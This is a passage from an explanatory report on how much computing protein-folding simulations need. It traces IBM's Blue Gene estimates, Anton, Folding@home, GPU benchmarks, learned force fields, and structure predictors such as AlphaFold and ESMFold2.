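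The folding time, however, was far too short for a protein of 300 amino acids. The formula that Kraljević and colleagues fitted to measured folding rates gives about half a minute for such a protein, nearly 30,000 times the millisecond in IBM's plan. The formula is typically off by a factor of sixteen, but even a time sixteen times shorter would be almost two seconds. Many proteins of that length fold as two or more separate units, which may be quicker. A folding time of one millisecond is typical of a chain of about 54 amino acids, and 0.1 milliseconds of a chain of about 37, so the estimates make more sense for small proteins than for the average-sized one IBM had promised.

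The simulated box may also have been too small. In the 2003 report, Fitch and colleagues give 30,000 atoms as typical for a folded protein of 200 amino acids in water, but a large unfolded protein can require 200,000 or more. An unfolded chain takes up more space, so the simulation has to include more water from the start.

Dividing each step among a million processors was another problem. To finish a trillion steps in a year, the machine would have had to complete each one in about 32 microseconds. The 2001 estimate allowed roughly a millisecond. *Petaflops Computing*, written around 2004, explains the difficulty with a formula known as Amdahl's law:

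speed-up = 1 ÷ (S + (1 − S) ÷ N)

N is the number of processors and S is the share of the work that only one processor can do at a time. If S is 1%, the program can never run more than 100 times as fast as on one processor. For a program to run even half a million times as fast on a million processors, S would have to be about one millionth.

The grid method makes this harder. In the rhodopsin simulation, a million processors would have had about nine pair forces each, but Fitch and colleagues could divide the Fourier transforms into only 16,384 separate pieces. The processors also have to exchange data across the whole machine at every step. By 2007, Blue Gene/L, the first machine IBM built in the project, could do a step in fewer than 600,000 clock cycles, or just under 0.9 milliseconds. Fitch and colleagues mention such short steps only for the small hairpin. A step that fast would have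 been good enough for the 2001 plan but about 27 times too slow for the 1999 one.

### Force fields and first principles

People sometimes describe these simulations as folding a protein "from first principles", because the program uses physics and doesn't look up the shapes of similar proteins. Chemists usually keep that phrase for calculations that start from quantum mechanics, the theory of how electrons and nuclei behave, without constants fitted to measurements of molecules. Folding simulations normally use something much simpler, a force field. This gives the energy of the atoms as a sum of terms, such as

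k × (r − r0)² for a bond of length r

A ÷ r^12 − B ÷ r^6 + C × q1 × q2 ÷ r for two unbonded atoms at distance r

A bond acts like a spring with a preferred length r0. Unbonded atoms repel each other at short distances and attract each other weakly a little further apart. The last term accounts for the electric force between their charges, q1 and q2. The force on an atom depends on how the total energy changes as the atom moves. Researchers choose most of the constants to fit laboratory measurements and quantum calculations on small molecules.

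In most force fields, each atom keeps a fixed charge, although in reality its electrons shift when other atoms approach. Small errors like this matter because a typical small protein is only about 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole more stable folded than unfolded. That is comparable to the energy of a few hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help hold the shape together. The difference is what remains after much larger energies nearly cancel, so a slightly wrong force field could make the wrong shape the stable one. IBM's 10^23 was an estimate of the computing needed to run the simulation, and the protein might still have misfolded because of the force field. Nobody could test this properly in 1999, because no computer could run long enough simulations.

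Quantum calculations avoid most of the fitting but need far more arithmetic. For large molecules, chemists usually use density functional theory, which calculates the energy from the density of the electrons. It is an approximation, and some versions contain fitted constants. In its standard form, the amount of computing grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice the size needs eight times as much. For CCSD(T), a more accurate method based on coupled cluster theory, the computing grows with the seventh power, so a molecule twice the size needs 128 times as much. For an exact solution within a given set of mathematical functions, the computing grows exponentially.

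A rough calculation shows what this means for a small protein of 20 amino acids, with about 300 atoms and 1,200 electrons. Suppose the program describes the electrons with ten functions per atom, or 3,000 in all. Density functional theory then has to solve a matrix problem that takes about 10 × 3,000³ FLOP. It has to do so perhaps ten times per step, because the electrons' positions depend on an electric field that they themselves help to create:

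10 × 3,000³ × 10 ≈ 3 × 10^12 FLOP per step

For the same molecule, a force field evaluates only about 45,000 pairs of atoms, even without a cutoff. At 50 FLOP per pair, that takes about 2 × 10^6 FLOP, roughly a million times less. With CCSD(T), the hardest part alone would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a month for one step at 10^15 FLOP/s.

These figures leave out the water. IBM's system had 32,000 atoms, about 107 times as many, so by the cube rule density functional theory would need

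3 × 10^12 × 107³ ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per step

That is about an hour per step on the planned machine, or more than ten million years for 10^11 steps. The real figure could be much lower, because electrons are affected mostly by what is near them, and chemists have used this to make the computing for large molecules grow only in proportion to their size. Simulating folding this way would still have been hopeless in 2001.

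### What Blue Gene did for protein science

IBM changed the machine considerably before building it. The project grew from a computer for molecular modelling into a family of more general-purpose ones (NERSC, *Blue Gene/L*). By 2003, IBM was looking for users in climate research, finance, weapons research and earthquake prediction (Crease, 2003, *IBM gears up to gene challenge*). The largest Blue Gene/L initially had a peak speed of 360 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a third of the original goal. The one IBM used for its own protein research had a peak of 112 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

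IBM's scientific aims became more modest too. *Petaflops Computing* reports that the team expected the new machine to routinely run simulations of hundreds of nanoseconds to microseconds. The 1999 goal of a millisecond was at least several hundred times longer than most of these.

The first results came before the machine was ready. Suits and colleagues ran 237 simulations of the hairpin, a chain of 16 amino acids, on an ordinary IBM supercomputer. Each covered about a nanosecond and began from a different shape. The team divided the shapes into groups and measured how often the hairpin moved from one group to another, hoping to calculate the folding rate without simulating the whole process in one run. The method works only if the hairpin's next move depends on its present group and not on how it got there, which was not true of the simple groups they had chosen.

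The team ran much longer simulations on Blue Gene/L itself. Fitch and colleagues list 26 runs of rhodopsin, each 100 nanoseconds long, and two longer runs totalling 3.5 microseconds. Rhodopsin, the protein that detects light in the eye, was already folded when these simulations began, so they were useful for studying how it moves and how the surrounding membrane affects it, but not how it folds. In 2007 the team was also simulating a fast-folding protein called lambda repressor.

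The closest work to the original aim was on lysozyme, an enzyme found in egg white. In *Massively parallel molecular dynamics simulations of lysozyme unfolding*, Zhou, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2008) simulated more than 10 microseconds in total, mostly in one-microsecond runs. They unfolded the protein with heat or chemicals to see how a single change in its sequence affected its stability. They also wanted to find out whether certain force fields could reproduce laboratory results. Unfolding is easier to simulate than folding because heat speeds it up. Simulating it can give clues about folding, but doesn't show that a program can find the right shape from a loose chain.

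None of these runs folded a 300-amino-acid protein, and IBM's history of the machine doesn't mention one. It describes Blue Gene's influence on energy-efficient computers and its later uses in fields such as battery design and climate science. In an undated talk abstract, *Large Scale Biomolecular Modeling with IBM Blue Gene*, Zhou wrote that how a protein folds "still remains largely a mystery", then listed work on misfolding, influenza antibodies and nanoparticles.

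In 2006 researchers also used a Blue Gene computer with 40,000 processors to predict protein structures with the program Rosetta. *SDSC Helps Speed High-Tech Drug Design* (Mueller, 2006) reports that a prediction that had previously taken weeks took less than three hours.

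## How folding simulations became cheaper

In October 1998, a year before IBM announced Blue Gene, *Pathways to a Protein Folding Intermediate Observed in a 1-Microsecond Simulation* (Duan and Kollman, 1998) reported a one-microsecond simulation of a protein in water. The longest earlier run of this kind had covered about five nanoseconds. The protein was the villin headpiece, a fragment of 36 amino acids that folds by itself. With about 3,000 water molecules, the system had fewer than 10,000 atoms. The simulation took half a billion steps of two femtoseconds each. It ran for about two months on a 256-processor Cray T3D and about two more months on its successor, the T3E, covering roughly 8 nanoseconds a day.

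The chain didn't fold. At most, it formed 80% of the right helices, and it spent about 150 nanoseconds in a compact shape that partly resembled the real one. Duan and Kollman had not expected it to fold, because they thought villin needed 10 to 100 microseconds to do so.

### From a microsecond to a millisecond

The next tenfold increase in simulated time took ten years. In 2008 another group used a supercomputer for more than three months to simulate 10 microseconds of FiP35, a small protein that folds in about 14 microseconds. The protein didn't fold in this simulation either.

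D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, then built Anton, a computer that ran only molecular dynamics. The first full machine, with 512 chips, began running in October 2008. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues) reported a run that simulated 1,031 microseconds, a hundred times longer than any before it. At the reported speed of 9.8 simulated microseconds a day, the run would have taken 15 weeks. The protein, BPTI, was already folded at the start, so the run did not simulate folding.

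Soon after, *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw, 2010) described a simulation in which the protein FiP35 started as a stretched-out chain and folded after 38 simulated microseconds. Its backbone ended up about 1 ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) from the structure known from X-rays, less than the length of a typical chemical bond. A variant of villin folded equally well after 68 microseconds. The team then ran two simulations of FiP35, each 100 microseconds long, at a temperature where it would keep folding and unfolding. It folded eight times and unfolded seven times. The average wait before folding was 10 microseconds, close to the 14 microseconds that laboratories had measured.

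A year later, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) extended this to twelve proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, all simulated with the same force field. Eleven of the original twelve folded to their known structures. The twelfth was unstable in the simulation, so the team replaced it with a relative of the same shape, which folded. The runs lasted between 100 microseconds and a millisecond each, about 8 milliseconds in total, and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For eight of the twelve proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the experimental structure. At about 16 microseconds a day, one Anton would take 500 days to simulate 8 milliseconds, but the laboratory had built four by 2009.

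These runs also showed how the proteins folded, which can't be seen from the final structure. In nine of the eleven proteins the team could analyse in this way, the parts of the structure formed in much the same order each time. The other two each had two distinct folding routes.

| Reported | Protein | Amino acids | Simulated time | Machine and running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Villin | 36 | 1 microsecond | 256-processor Crays, about 4 months | Did not fold |
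| 2008 | FiP35 | 35 | 10 microseconds | General-purpose supercomputer, over 3 months | Did not fold |
| 2009 | BPTI | 58 | 1,031 microseconds | Anton, about 15 weeks | Already folded |
| 2010 | FiP35 | 35 | 2 × 100 microseconds | Anton, about 6 days each (estimated) | 15 folding or unfolding events |
| 2011 | Twelve proteins | 10 to 80 | About 8 milliseconds in total | Anton, about 500 machine-days (estimated) | Over 400 events |

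### Joining many short runs

Folding@home, which Vijay Pande started at Stanford University in 2000, ran simulations on volunteers' idle home computers. The internet is far too slow for these computers to share the work of a single time step, so each ran its own short simulation.

This works because a small protein spends most of its folding time waiting. The chain wriggles about until it happens to cross into the folded shape, and the crossing itself is quick. If the average wait is τ, a much shorter run of length t has a chance of about t ÷ τ of including a crossing:

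expected folding events = number of runs × t ÷ τ

If the average wait before a protein folds is 10 microseconds, 10,000 runs of 20 nanoseconds each should produce about 20 folding events. The project used this method on tens of thousands of computers and estimated that villin folds in about 5 microseconds.

The 10,000 runs add up to 200 microseconds, the same as one long run in which the protein folds 20 times. So the method reduces the time researchers have to wait, but not the number of operations. The formula also leaves out the time the protein takes to make the crossing itself. In Shaw's simulations, this took FiP35 0.4 microseconds on average, so a run of 20 nanoseconds would almost never include a complete crossing.

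A Markov state model solves this by combining runs that each show only part of the journey. Researchers sort the shapes from all the runs into groups, called states, and count how often the chain moves from one state to another in a fixed interval. Suppose there are three states, loose, half folded and folded, and the interval is 10 nanoseconds. A loose chain has a 1% chance of becoming half folded in each interval. A half-folded chain has a 1% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of coming loose again. If a is the average number of intervals needed to fold from the loose state, and b the number from the half-folded state, then

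a = 100 + b

b = 50 + ½ × a

which gives a = 300, or 3 microseconds. No run has to go all the way from loose to folded, as long as there are enough runs showing each of the moves.

The answer is right only if the chain's next move depends on its present state alone, a condition that failed for Suits and colleagues' hairpin. Researchers can test this condition by repeating the calculation with a longer interval, which should give the same folding time. If the time changes, using smaller states may help, but it also requires more data.

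*Molecular simulation of ab initio protein folding for a millisecond folder NTL9(1-39)* reports simulations of a protein of 39 amino acids that takes an average of 1.6 milliseconds to fold in experiments, a rate of about 640 times a second. The longest runs covered only about 40 microseconds, so each had about a 2.5% chance of including a folding event. A few did, and the estimated folding rate agreed well with the measured one. The Markov model had 2,000 states, but the ten main pathways passed through only 14 of them. To save computing, the simulations replaced the water with a uniform medium.

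Markov models can also reduce the number of operations, because researchers can start new runs from the states they know least about instead of waiting for the chain to reach them by chance. The size of the reduction depends on the protein.

### Fewer forces and longer steps

IBM's 2001 estimate included a force between every pair of atoms. With the grid method, a program calculates separate forces only for pairs within a cutoff distance.

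The saving is easy to work out for DHFR, an enzyme that programmers often use to test speed. With its water, it has 23,558 atoms in a cube 6.22 nanometres across, or about 98 atoms per cubic nanometre. A sphere with a radius of 0.9 nanometres holds about 300 of them. Counting each pair once gives

½ × 23,558 × 300 ≈ 3.5 million pairs

IBM's way of counting would give 23,558², or 555 million, about 160 times as many.

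The number of pairs depends on the cutoff, and the best cutoff depends on the machine. Shaw and colleagues compared a cutoff of 0.9 nanometres with one of 1.3 nanometres, which triples the number of pairs but allows a coarser grid. On an ordinary processor core, the longer cutoff increased the time for one step from 88.5 to 184.5 milliseconds. On Anton, it reduced the time from 39 to 15 microseconds, because Anton computes pair forces much faster than it handles the grid.

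Longer time steps are a simpler way to save computing, since doubling the step halves the number of steps. Holding the bonds to hydrogen at a fixed length allows steps of 2 or 2.5 femtoseconds. D. E. Shaw Research's *Desmond GPU Performance* (2021) explains how to reach 4. The program makes each hydrogen atom four times as heavy, which slows it down, and takes the extra mass from neighbouring atoms, so the oxygen in a water molecule weighs 10 units instead of 16. This alters how fast the atoms move, but in theory it doesn't change how much time the protein spends in each shape. When the developers of Amber, a widely used simulation program, tested both step lengths on DHFR, an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card simulated 883 nanoseconds a day with steps of 2 femtoseconds and 1,639 with steps of 4.

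### Chips built for computing forces

Machines with special circuits for molecular dynamics existed before Anton. *Petaflops Computing* describes one at the RIKEN institute in Japan that had a peak speed of 78 × 10^12 FLOP/s and achieved 8.6 × 10^12 in 2001. It had separate chips for pair forces and for the long-range part.

Making only the pair forces faster has a limited effect. On an ordinary processor core they take 64% of the time, according to Shaw and colleagues, so even if they took no time at all, the program could run only

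1 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.8 times as fast

Anton's designers therefore changed the method to suit the chip. They rewrote the step that spreads the atoms' charges over the grid as interactions between atoms and grid points, so that the circuits for pair forces could handle that step too. Together with the longer cutoff, this left the programmable processors with about 4% of the work an ordinary core had done.

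Each Anton chip has 32 of these circuits. They use fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced and have no exponent. A 32-bit adder for such numbers is about a tenth of the size of a floating-point one and takes a quarter of the time. Anton therefore does very few floating-point operations (FLOP), and any figure for its speed in FLOP/s is a floating-point equivalent of its fixed-point work.

Fast arithmetic would have been of little use if the chips had spent most of each step waiting for one another. A message between Anton chips takes tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds in an ordinary cluster. Shaw and colleagues report 16.4 microseconds a day for DHFR with steps of 2.5 femtoseconds, or

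86,400 seconds ÷ (6.6 × 10^9 steps) ≈ 13 microseconds per step

IBM's 1999 plan would have needed a million processors to finish each step in 32 microseconds. The laboratory had simulated at most 0.47 microseconds of DHFR a day on an ordinary cluster. The cluster had 512 nodes with eight cores each, but the program used only two cores per node because using more made it slower.

The third version of Anton, from 2021, is much more powerful than earlier versions. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) reports that each chip has 31.8 billion transistors and uses 360 watts, up from 0.2 billion and 30 watts in the first version. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that 512 of these chips can simulate 100 microseconds of motion per day for a million atoms. *RFP for Anton 3, a specialized MD supercomputer* (Madrid, 2025) invited biomedical researchers outside the company to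 apply for free time on an Anton 3 in Pittsburgh. The machine is most useful for large systems. *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025) gives its best range as 500,000 to 6 million atoms, far more than a small protein and its water.

Graphics chips have improved greatly over the same period. In Amber's tests, one RTX 4090 simulated a virus of about a million atoms at 79 nanoseconds a day. Anton 3 is nearly 1,300 times as fast at that size, but it uses 512 chips, so each is only about 2.5 times as fast as the graphics card. Anton 3's greatest advantage is that its chips can all work on the same step without slowing each other down.

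Newer graphics chips no longer speed up a single simulation of a small protein by much. Exxact's *AMBER Molecular Dynamics NVIDIA GPU Benchmarks* gives 1,655 nanoseconds a day for DHFR on the RTX 5090, only 1% more than Amber's figure for the RTX 4090. On the million-atom virus, the newer card is 39% faster. The DHFR system, with 24,000 atoms, is too small to use all of a modern chip, but the chip can run several such simulations at once. Better chips therefore allow more short runs, which suits Markov models.

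### A hundred microseconds, then and now

IBM estimated in 2001 that 100 microseconds of a system with 32,000 atoms would take about three years. FAU's *GROMACS 2024.1 on brand new GPGPUs* (2024), a set of tests by a German university's computing centre, includes a system of almost the same size. One Nvidia H100 chip simulated 31,889 atoms at 1.033 microseconds a day, so 100 microseconds would take

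100 ÷ 1.033 ≈ 97 days

| Machine | Atoms | Microseconds a day | Time for 100 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crays, 1998 | Under 10,000 | 0.008 | 33 years |
| Blue Gene as planned in 2001 | 32,000 | 0.09 | 3 years |
| Ordinary cluster, 2008 | 23,558 | 0.47 | 7 months |
| Anton, 2009 | 23,558 | 16.4 | 6 days |
| One H100, 2024 | 31,889 | 1.03 | 97 days |
| One RTX 4090, 2023 | 23,558 | 1.64 | 61 days |

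A single H100 is thus 12 times as fast as IBM expected a machine with a million processors to be. The chip itself is slower than that machine would have been. Its peak is about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, or a seventeenth of the planned 10^15. The gain must therefore come from doing fewer operations. In 97 days the chip can do at most

97 × 86,400 × 6 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

which is 200 times less than IBM's 10^23. Dividing 200 by 17 gives the factor of 12.

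The true number of operations is probably lower still, because the chip doesn't work at its peak. With 50 FLOP for each of the 6.7 million pairs within the cutoff, and steps of 2 femtoseconds, the pair forces need

6.7 × 10^6 × 50 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

or about 6,000 times less than IBM's total. A factor of 150 comes from the number of pairs, 2 from the longer step, and 20 from allowing 50 operations for each force instead of 1,000.

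Most of this reduction comes from methods that programmers already had in 2001 but the estimate left out. IBM's figure of 1,000 instructions per force also presumably included overheads that the figure of 50 excludes. Longer steps of 4 femtoseconds came into common use later, but they reduce the computing by only another factor of two.

The price of computing has fallen much further. IBM planned to spend $100 million on Blue Gene, while the RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600. Anton's hardware brought a different kind of gain: it simulated 100 microseconds in six days, when the fastest ordinary cluster of the time would have needed seven months, using a method that required more arithmetic per step.

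### Force fields learned from quantum calculations

All these simulations used force fields with simple formulas and fixed charges. Quantum calculations are too slow to run at every step, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the results.

AI2BMD, which Tong Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a neural network to approximate quantum calculations for whole proteins. The program cuts a protein into small overlapping pieces of 21 kinds. The network, trained on about 20 million quantum calculations for such pieces, predicts the energy of each piece and the forces on its atoms, and the program combines the results. For whole proteins, the forces differed from those of density functional theory by about 2 kilocalories per mole per ångström on average, compared with about 8 for an ordinary force field.

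For Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids, one step took 0.072 seconds with AI2BMD and 21 minutes with density functional theory, so the network was about 17,500 times as fast. But with steps of one femtosecond, it could still simulate only

86,400 ÷ 0.072 × 10^-6 ≈ 1.2 nanoseconds a day

Amber's ordinary force field runs Trp-cage at 1,482 nanoseconds a day on an RTX 4090, with a uniform medium in place of the water. The learned force field is roughly a thousand times slower, though the hardware and the treatment of water differ. Simulating 100 microseconds with it would take more than 200 years. The team still saw proteins fold and unfold, in simulations totalling several hundred nanoseconds.

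AI2BMD's accuracy is also judged against density functional theory, which is an approximation, and AI2BMD still models the surrounding water with a conventional force field. *Transferable Implicit Solvent Machine Learning Potential for Drugs and Proteins* (2026) avoids simulating the water by including its average effect in the learned model. This removes most of the atoms from the simulation, but it also loses the effects of individual water molecules.

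Another way to reduce the computation is to use machine learning only to choose the constants in an ordinary force field. In *Learning consistent molecular mechanics force fields from first principles*, Günes, Seute and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this from quantum calculations. Earlier networks of this type learned the constants for chemical bonds but took those for unbonded atoms from older force fields. The new one learns both together. Once the constants are set, the simulation should run about as fast as any other with the same formulas, though those formulas also limit its accuracy. Günes and colleagues still call such force fields the "workhorse" for large simulations, even though fully learned models are approaching quantum accuracy.

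Nicholas Charron, Cecilia Clementi and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to build a less detailed model of proteins. It leaves out water and represents each amino acid by a few beads, and it runs orders of magnitude faster than a simulation of every atom. It folded small proteins unlike those in its training data. However, it was trained on simulations that used an ordinary force field, so it is likely to repeat that force field's errors.

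### Slow proteins and wrong forces

Researchers chose the proteins in these simulations because they fold unusually fast. Kubelka, Hofrichter and Eaton (2004), in *The protein folding ‘speed limit’*, estimated that a chain of N amino acids can't fold in much less than N ÷ 100 microseconds. For 100 amino acids the limit is one microsecond, but the formula that Kraljević and colleagues fitted to measured rates gives 40 milliseconds, 40,000 times as long. At 16.4 microseconds a day, Anton would need almost seven years to simulate that, and one H100 more than a century. For 300 amino acids, the size IBM had in mind, the same formula gives half a minute, which would take Anton about 5,000 years to simulate, even without allowing for the larger box of water. If the formula overestimated the folding time by its typical error, a factor of sixteen, Anton would still need about 300 years.

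Markov models let researchers spread this work over many machines, but the runs must cover every important step, including the rarest. Researchers may not know which steps those are until they have seen the protein fold.

Faster computers also don't correct the force field. After the 10-microsecond run of FiP35 failed in 2008, follow-up work indicated that the force field was at fault, so a longer run might never have produced the right shape. Shaw's team succeeded with a modified force field as well as a faster machine. Even then, FiP35's simulated melting temperature, at which half the chains are folded, was about 40 degrees too high. In the millisecond run of BPTI, the protein spent only 27% of the time in the shape known from crystals and 56% in another. This disagreed with experiments, but an energy error of only a few times the energy of random thermal motion is enough to produce such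 a difference.

Longer simulations make errors easier to find. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains that folding is a demanding test because small errors in the backbone's energy add up along the chain. Folding both a protein made of helices and one made of flat sheets with the same force field is harder still, since an error that favours helices can help with the first but would hurt the second. The force field that Lindorff-Larsen used folded both kinds, but the three proteins that differed most from their laboratory structures were all bundles of three helices, which may point to a remaining fault.

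A simulation can also reach the right final shape while getting other things wrong. *Protein folding*, a critical review, accepts that the Anton runs folded small proteins correctly but cites Tobin Sosnick and colleagues, who compared simulations with experiments and found that the simulated chains formed too many hydrogen bonds with themselves even when stretched out and unfolded. If the unfolded chain is wrong in this way, the simulated route and folding time may be wrong too.

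## Predicting a protein's structure without simulating its folding

Predicting a protein's final shape doesn't require following the chain as it folds. Anfinsen's experiments suggested that the folded shape is usually the most stable one, so any search that finds the most stable shape will do. The sequences of related proteins and the structures already determined in laboratories also provide a great deal of evidence about folded shapes.

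### Evidence from related proteins

Most proteins belong to families that descend from a common ancestor. Their sequences have diverged, but their shapes usually remain similar, because organisms with a mutation that ruins an important protein tend to die out. If a laboratory has determined the structure of one member of a family, a program can use it as a template to predict the structures of the others.

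Related sequences help predict a protein's structure even when nobody knows the structure of any protein in the family, because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* describes. Suppose position 12 in a protein is positively charged and touches position 57, which is negative. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart, but a second mutation that makes position 57 positive would restore the attraction. If the two positions mutated independently, and each was positive half the time and negative the other half, they would have opposite charges in about 50 of 100 related sequences. If they have opposite charges in 95, they probably touch.

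A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions. Knowing which few hundred of those pairs are close together rules out nearly all the shapes the chain could take. A simulation would have to find the same pairs by computing forces.

### Rosetta's search

Rosetta, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, searches for a low-energy structure by assembling short fragments of known proteins and swapping fragments at random. It scores each candidate with a formula based partly on physics and partly on statistics from known structures. It doesn't simulate the chain's motion over time, so it doesn't need femtosecond steps.

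The team's 2006 run on a Blue Gene computer was an entry in CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. According to Mueller, the run used more than 40,000 processors to generate about 120,000 candidates, and the team submitted the best one. That is about one processor-hour per candidate. Each processor had a peak speed of 2.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s, so three hours allowed at most

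40,000 × 2.8 × 10^9 × 10,800 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about 80,000 times less than IBM's estimate of 10^23 for simulating one folding. But the candidates could all differ greatly from the real protein, or an error in the energy formula could rank a wrong shape above the right one.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the fourteenth CASP, in 2020. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a neural network that goes from sequences to atomic positions in several steps:

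1. The program searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein and lines them up in a table, with a row for each relative and a column for each position in the chain. It can also use a few known structures as templates.
2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to represent how the two are arranged in space.
3. The network refines both tables in 48 rounds. Correlated mutations in the first table alter the second, which in turn affects how the network uses the first. The network also compares pairs in groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.
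4. The network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and turns them into place. The chain may be broken at this stage, so one part can move without dragging the rest along.
5. The program feeds the result back through the network three more times, and estimates how accurate it is at each position.

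The conventional physics of a folding simulation is used only in a final adjustment, where an Amber force field removes overlapping atoms and other small faults but doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

The predicted structure improves from one round to the next. Jumper and colleagues extracted these intermediate structures and found that the network got one bacterial protein's structure right within the first few rounds, but kept rearranging a coronavirus protein almost to the end. This shows how hard each structure was for the network to predict. It isn't evidence about how quickly the real chains fold or which parts form first, even though the successive structures can look like folding.

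DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. It repeatedly adjusted the network to reduce the errors in its predictions of these structures. It then trained the network again from scratch on both these structures and an earlier version's most confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

In CASP, half of AlphaFold's predictions had a backbone error below 0.96 ångströms, measured without the worst-placed 5% of each protein. The next best group's median was 2.8 ångströms. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer chains that had no close match among the training structures.

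The network's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from, although having more than 100 added little. It was also much less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other chains.

### Training cost and cost per protein

Jumper and colleagues give training times but not FLOP. One can estimate the FLOP by multiplying the hardware's peak speed by the time and by the share of that speed the program really uses, one of two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Training one AlphaFold model took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. These come on boards of eight cores. A LessWrong post, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, puts a board's peak at 420 × 10^12 FLOP/s and assumes that programs use a third of it. With 16 boards, training took

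16 × 420 × 10^12 × 950,000 seconds × ⅓ ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP

The post counts four cores per board instead of eight. Counting eight would double the answer. DeepMind trained five models, so the total is about 10^22 FLOP, not counting earlier versions and failed experiments. Training all five took about a tenth of the computing that IBM had estimated for folding one protein.

Predicting a structure takes far less. For a protein of 384 amino acids, one model needs 1.1 minutes on a V100 graphics chip:

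66 seconds × 100 × 10^12 × ⅓ ≈ 2 × 10^15 FLOP

Running all five models and choosing the most confident result takes about 10^16. The search for related sequences adds some time on ordinary processors.

One prediction thus takes about 50 million times less computing than IBM's estimate. It is fairer to compare it with current simulation methods, which need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for the pair forces, or 10,000 times as much as a prediction. But for a protein of 300 amino acids that folds in half a minute, a simulation would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, several billion times more than a prediction. The ratio varies this much because the computing needed for a prediction depends only on the length of the chain, not on the folding time.

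Training also adds very little to the cost of each structure. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, contains over 260 million predictions. Divided among them, the training comes to

10^22 ÷ (2.6 × 10^8) ≈ 4 × 10^13 FLOP each

or about 2% of the cost of one prediction. Training and running would have cost the same after about five million predictions. At 2 × 10^15 each, the whole database took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, only five times what IBM had estimated for one protein.

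These figures leave out the laboratory work that produced the structures DeepMind needed to train the network. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that in early 2024 the archive had about one experimental structure for every thousand that AlphaFold had predicted.

### Faster and broader predictors

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It now has many competitors. Biohub, a research organisation in California, released one of the newest, ESMFold2, in May 2026 (Biohub, 2026). It uses a language model that Biohub trained to predict amino acids in about 2.8 billion protein sequences, much as a text model predicts words. The model learns patterns from related proteins during training, so ESMFold2 can work from a single sequence without searching a database. Biohub has published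 1.1 billion predicted structures.

ESMFold2 takes 15.8 seconds on an H100 chip to predict the structure of a chain of 1,024 amino acids, and a smaller version takes 9.4 seconds, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. AlphaFold 3 is about 1.3 times slower than the full version. The full version needs about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, assuming again that the chip runs at one third of its peak, which is about 10^15 FLOP/s for the H100. AlphaFold 2 would probably take about 13 minutes on a V100 for a chain of this length, or 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, based on its published times for shorter and longer chains. ESMFold2 is therefore about 50 times faster than AlphaFold 2, with a factor of roughly ten coming from the newer chip and a factor of five from needing less arithmetic.

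Some of the saving comes from doing more of the computing in advance, during training. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models took about ten times as much computing to train as specialised models like AlphaFold. One of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times IBM's estimate for simulating a single folding. Even that would come to only about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per structure if divided among 1.1 billion structures.

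The structures of complexes of several molecules are still difficult to predict. Neurohive reports that ESMFold2 acceptably predicts how an antibody attaches to its target in 50% of cases from sequences alone and in 53% with an alignment of related sequences, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. Generating 1,000 predictions and choosing the one with the highest confidence score raised ESMFold2's rate from 49% to 65%, so extra computing still improves results on these problems.

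### Generating a range of shapes

Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and even a stable one occasionally unfolds. A simulation can show how much time a protein spends in each shape, but only if it runs long enough for the protein to visit each one several times. BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, generates a sample of shapes directly. The review *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) calls it the largest effort so far to build such a generator that works across different proteins.

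*Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates the different shapes a protein takes. The first part of AlphaFold 2 processes the protein's sequence once. A second network then starts from random positions and removes the randomness in 30 to 50 steps to produce one shape. Starting from other random positions produces other shapes. If the network has learned well, each shape appears in the sample in the same proportion as in a test tube.

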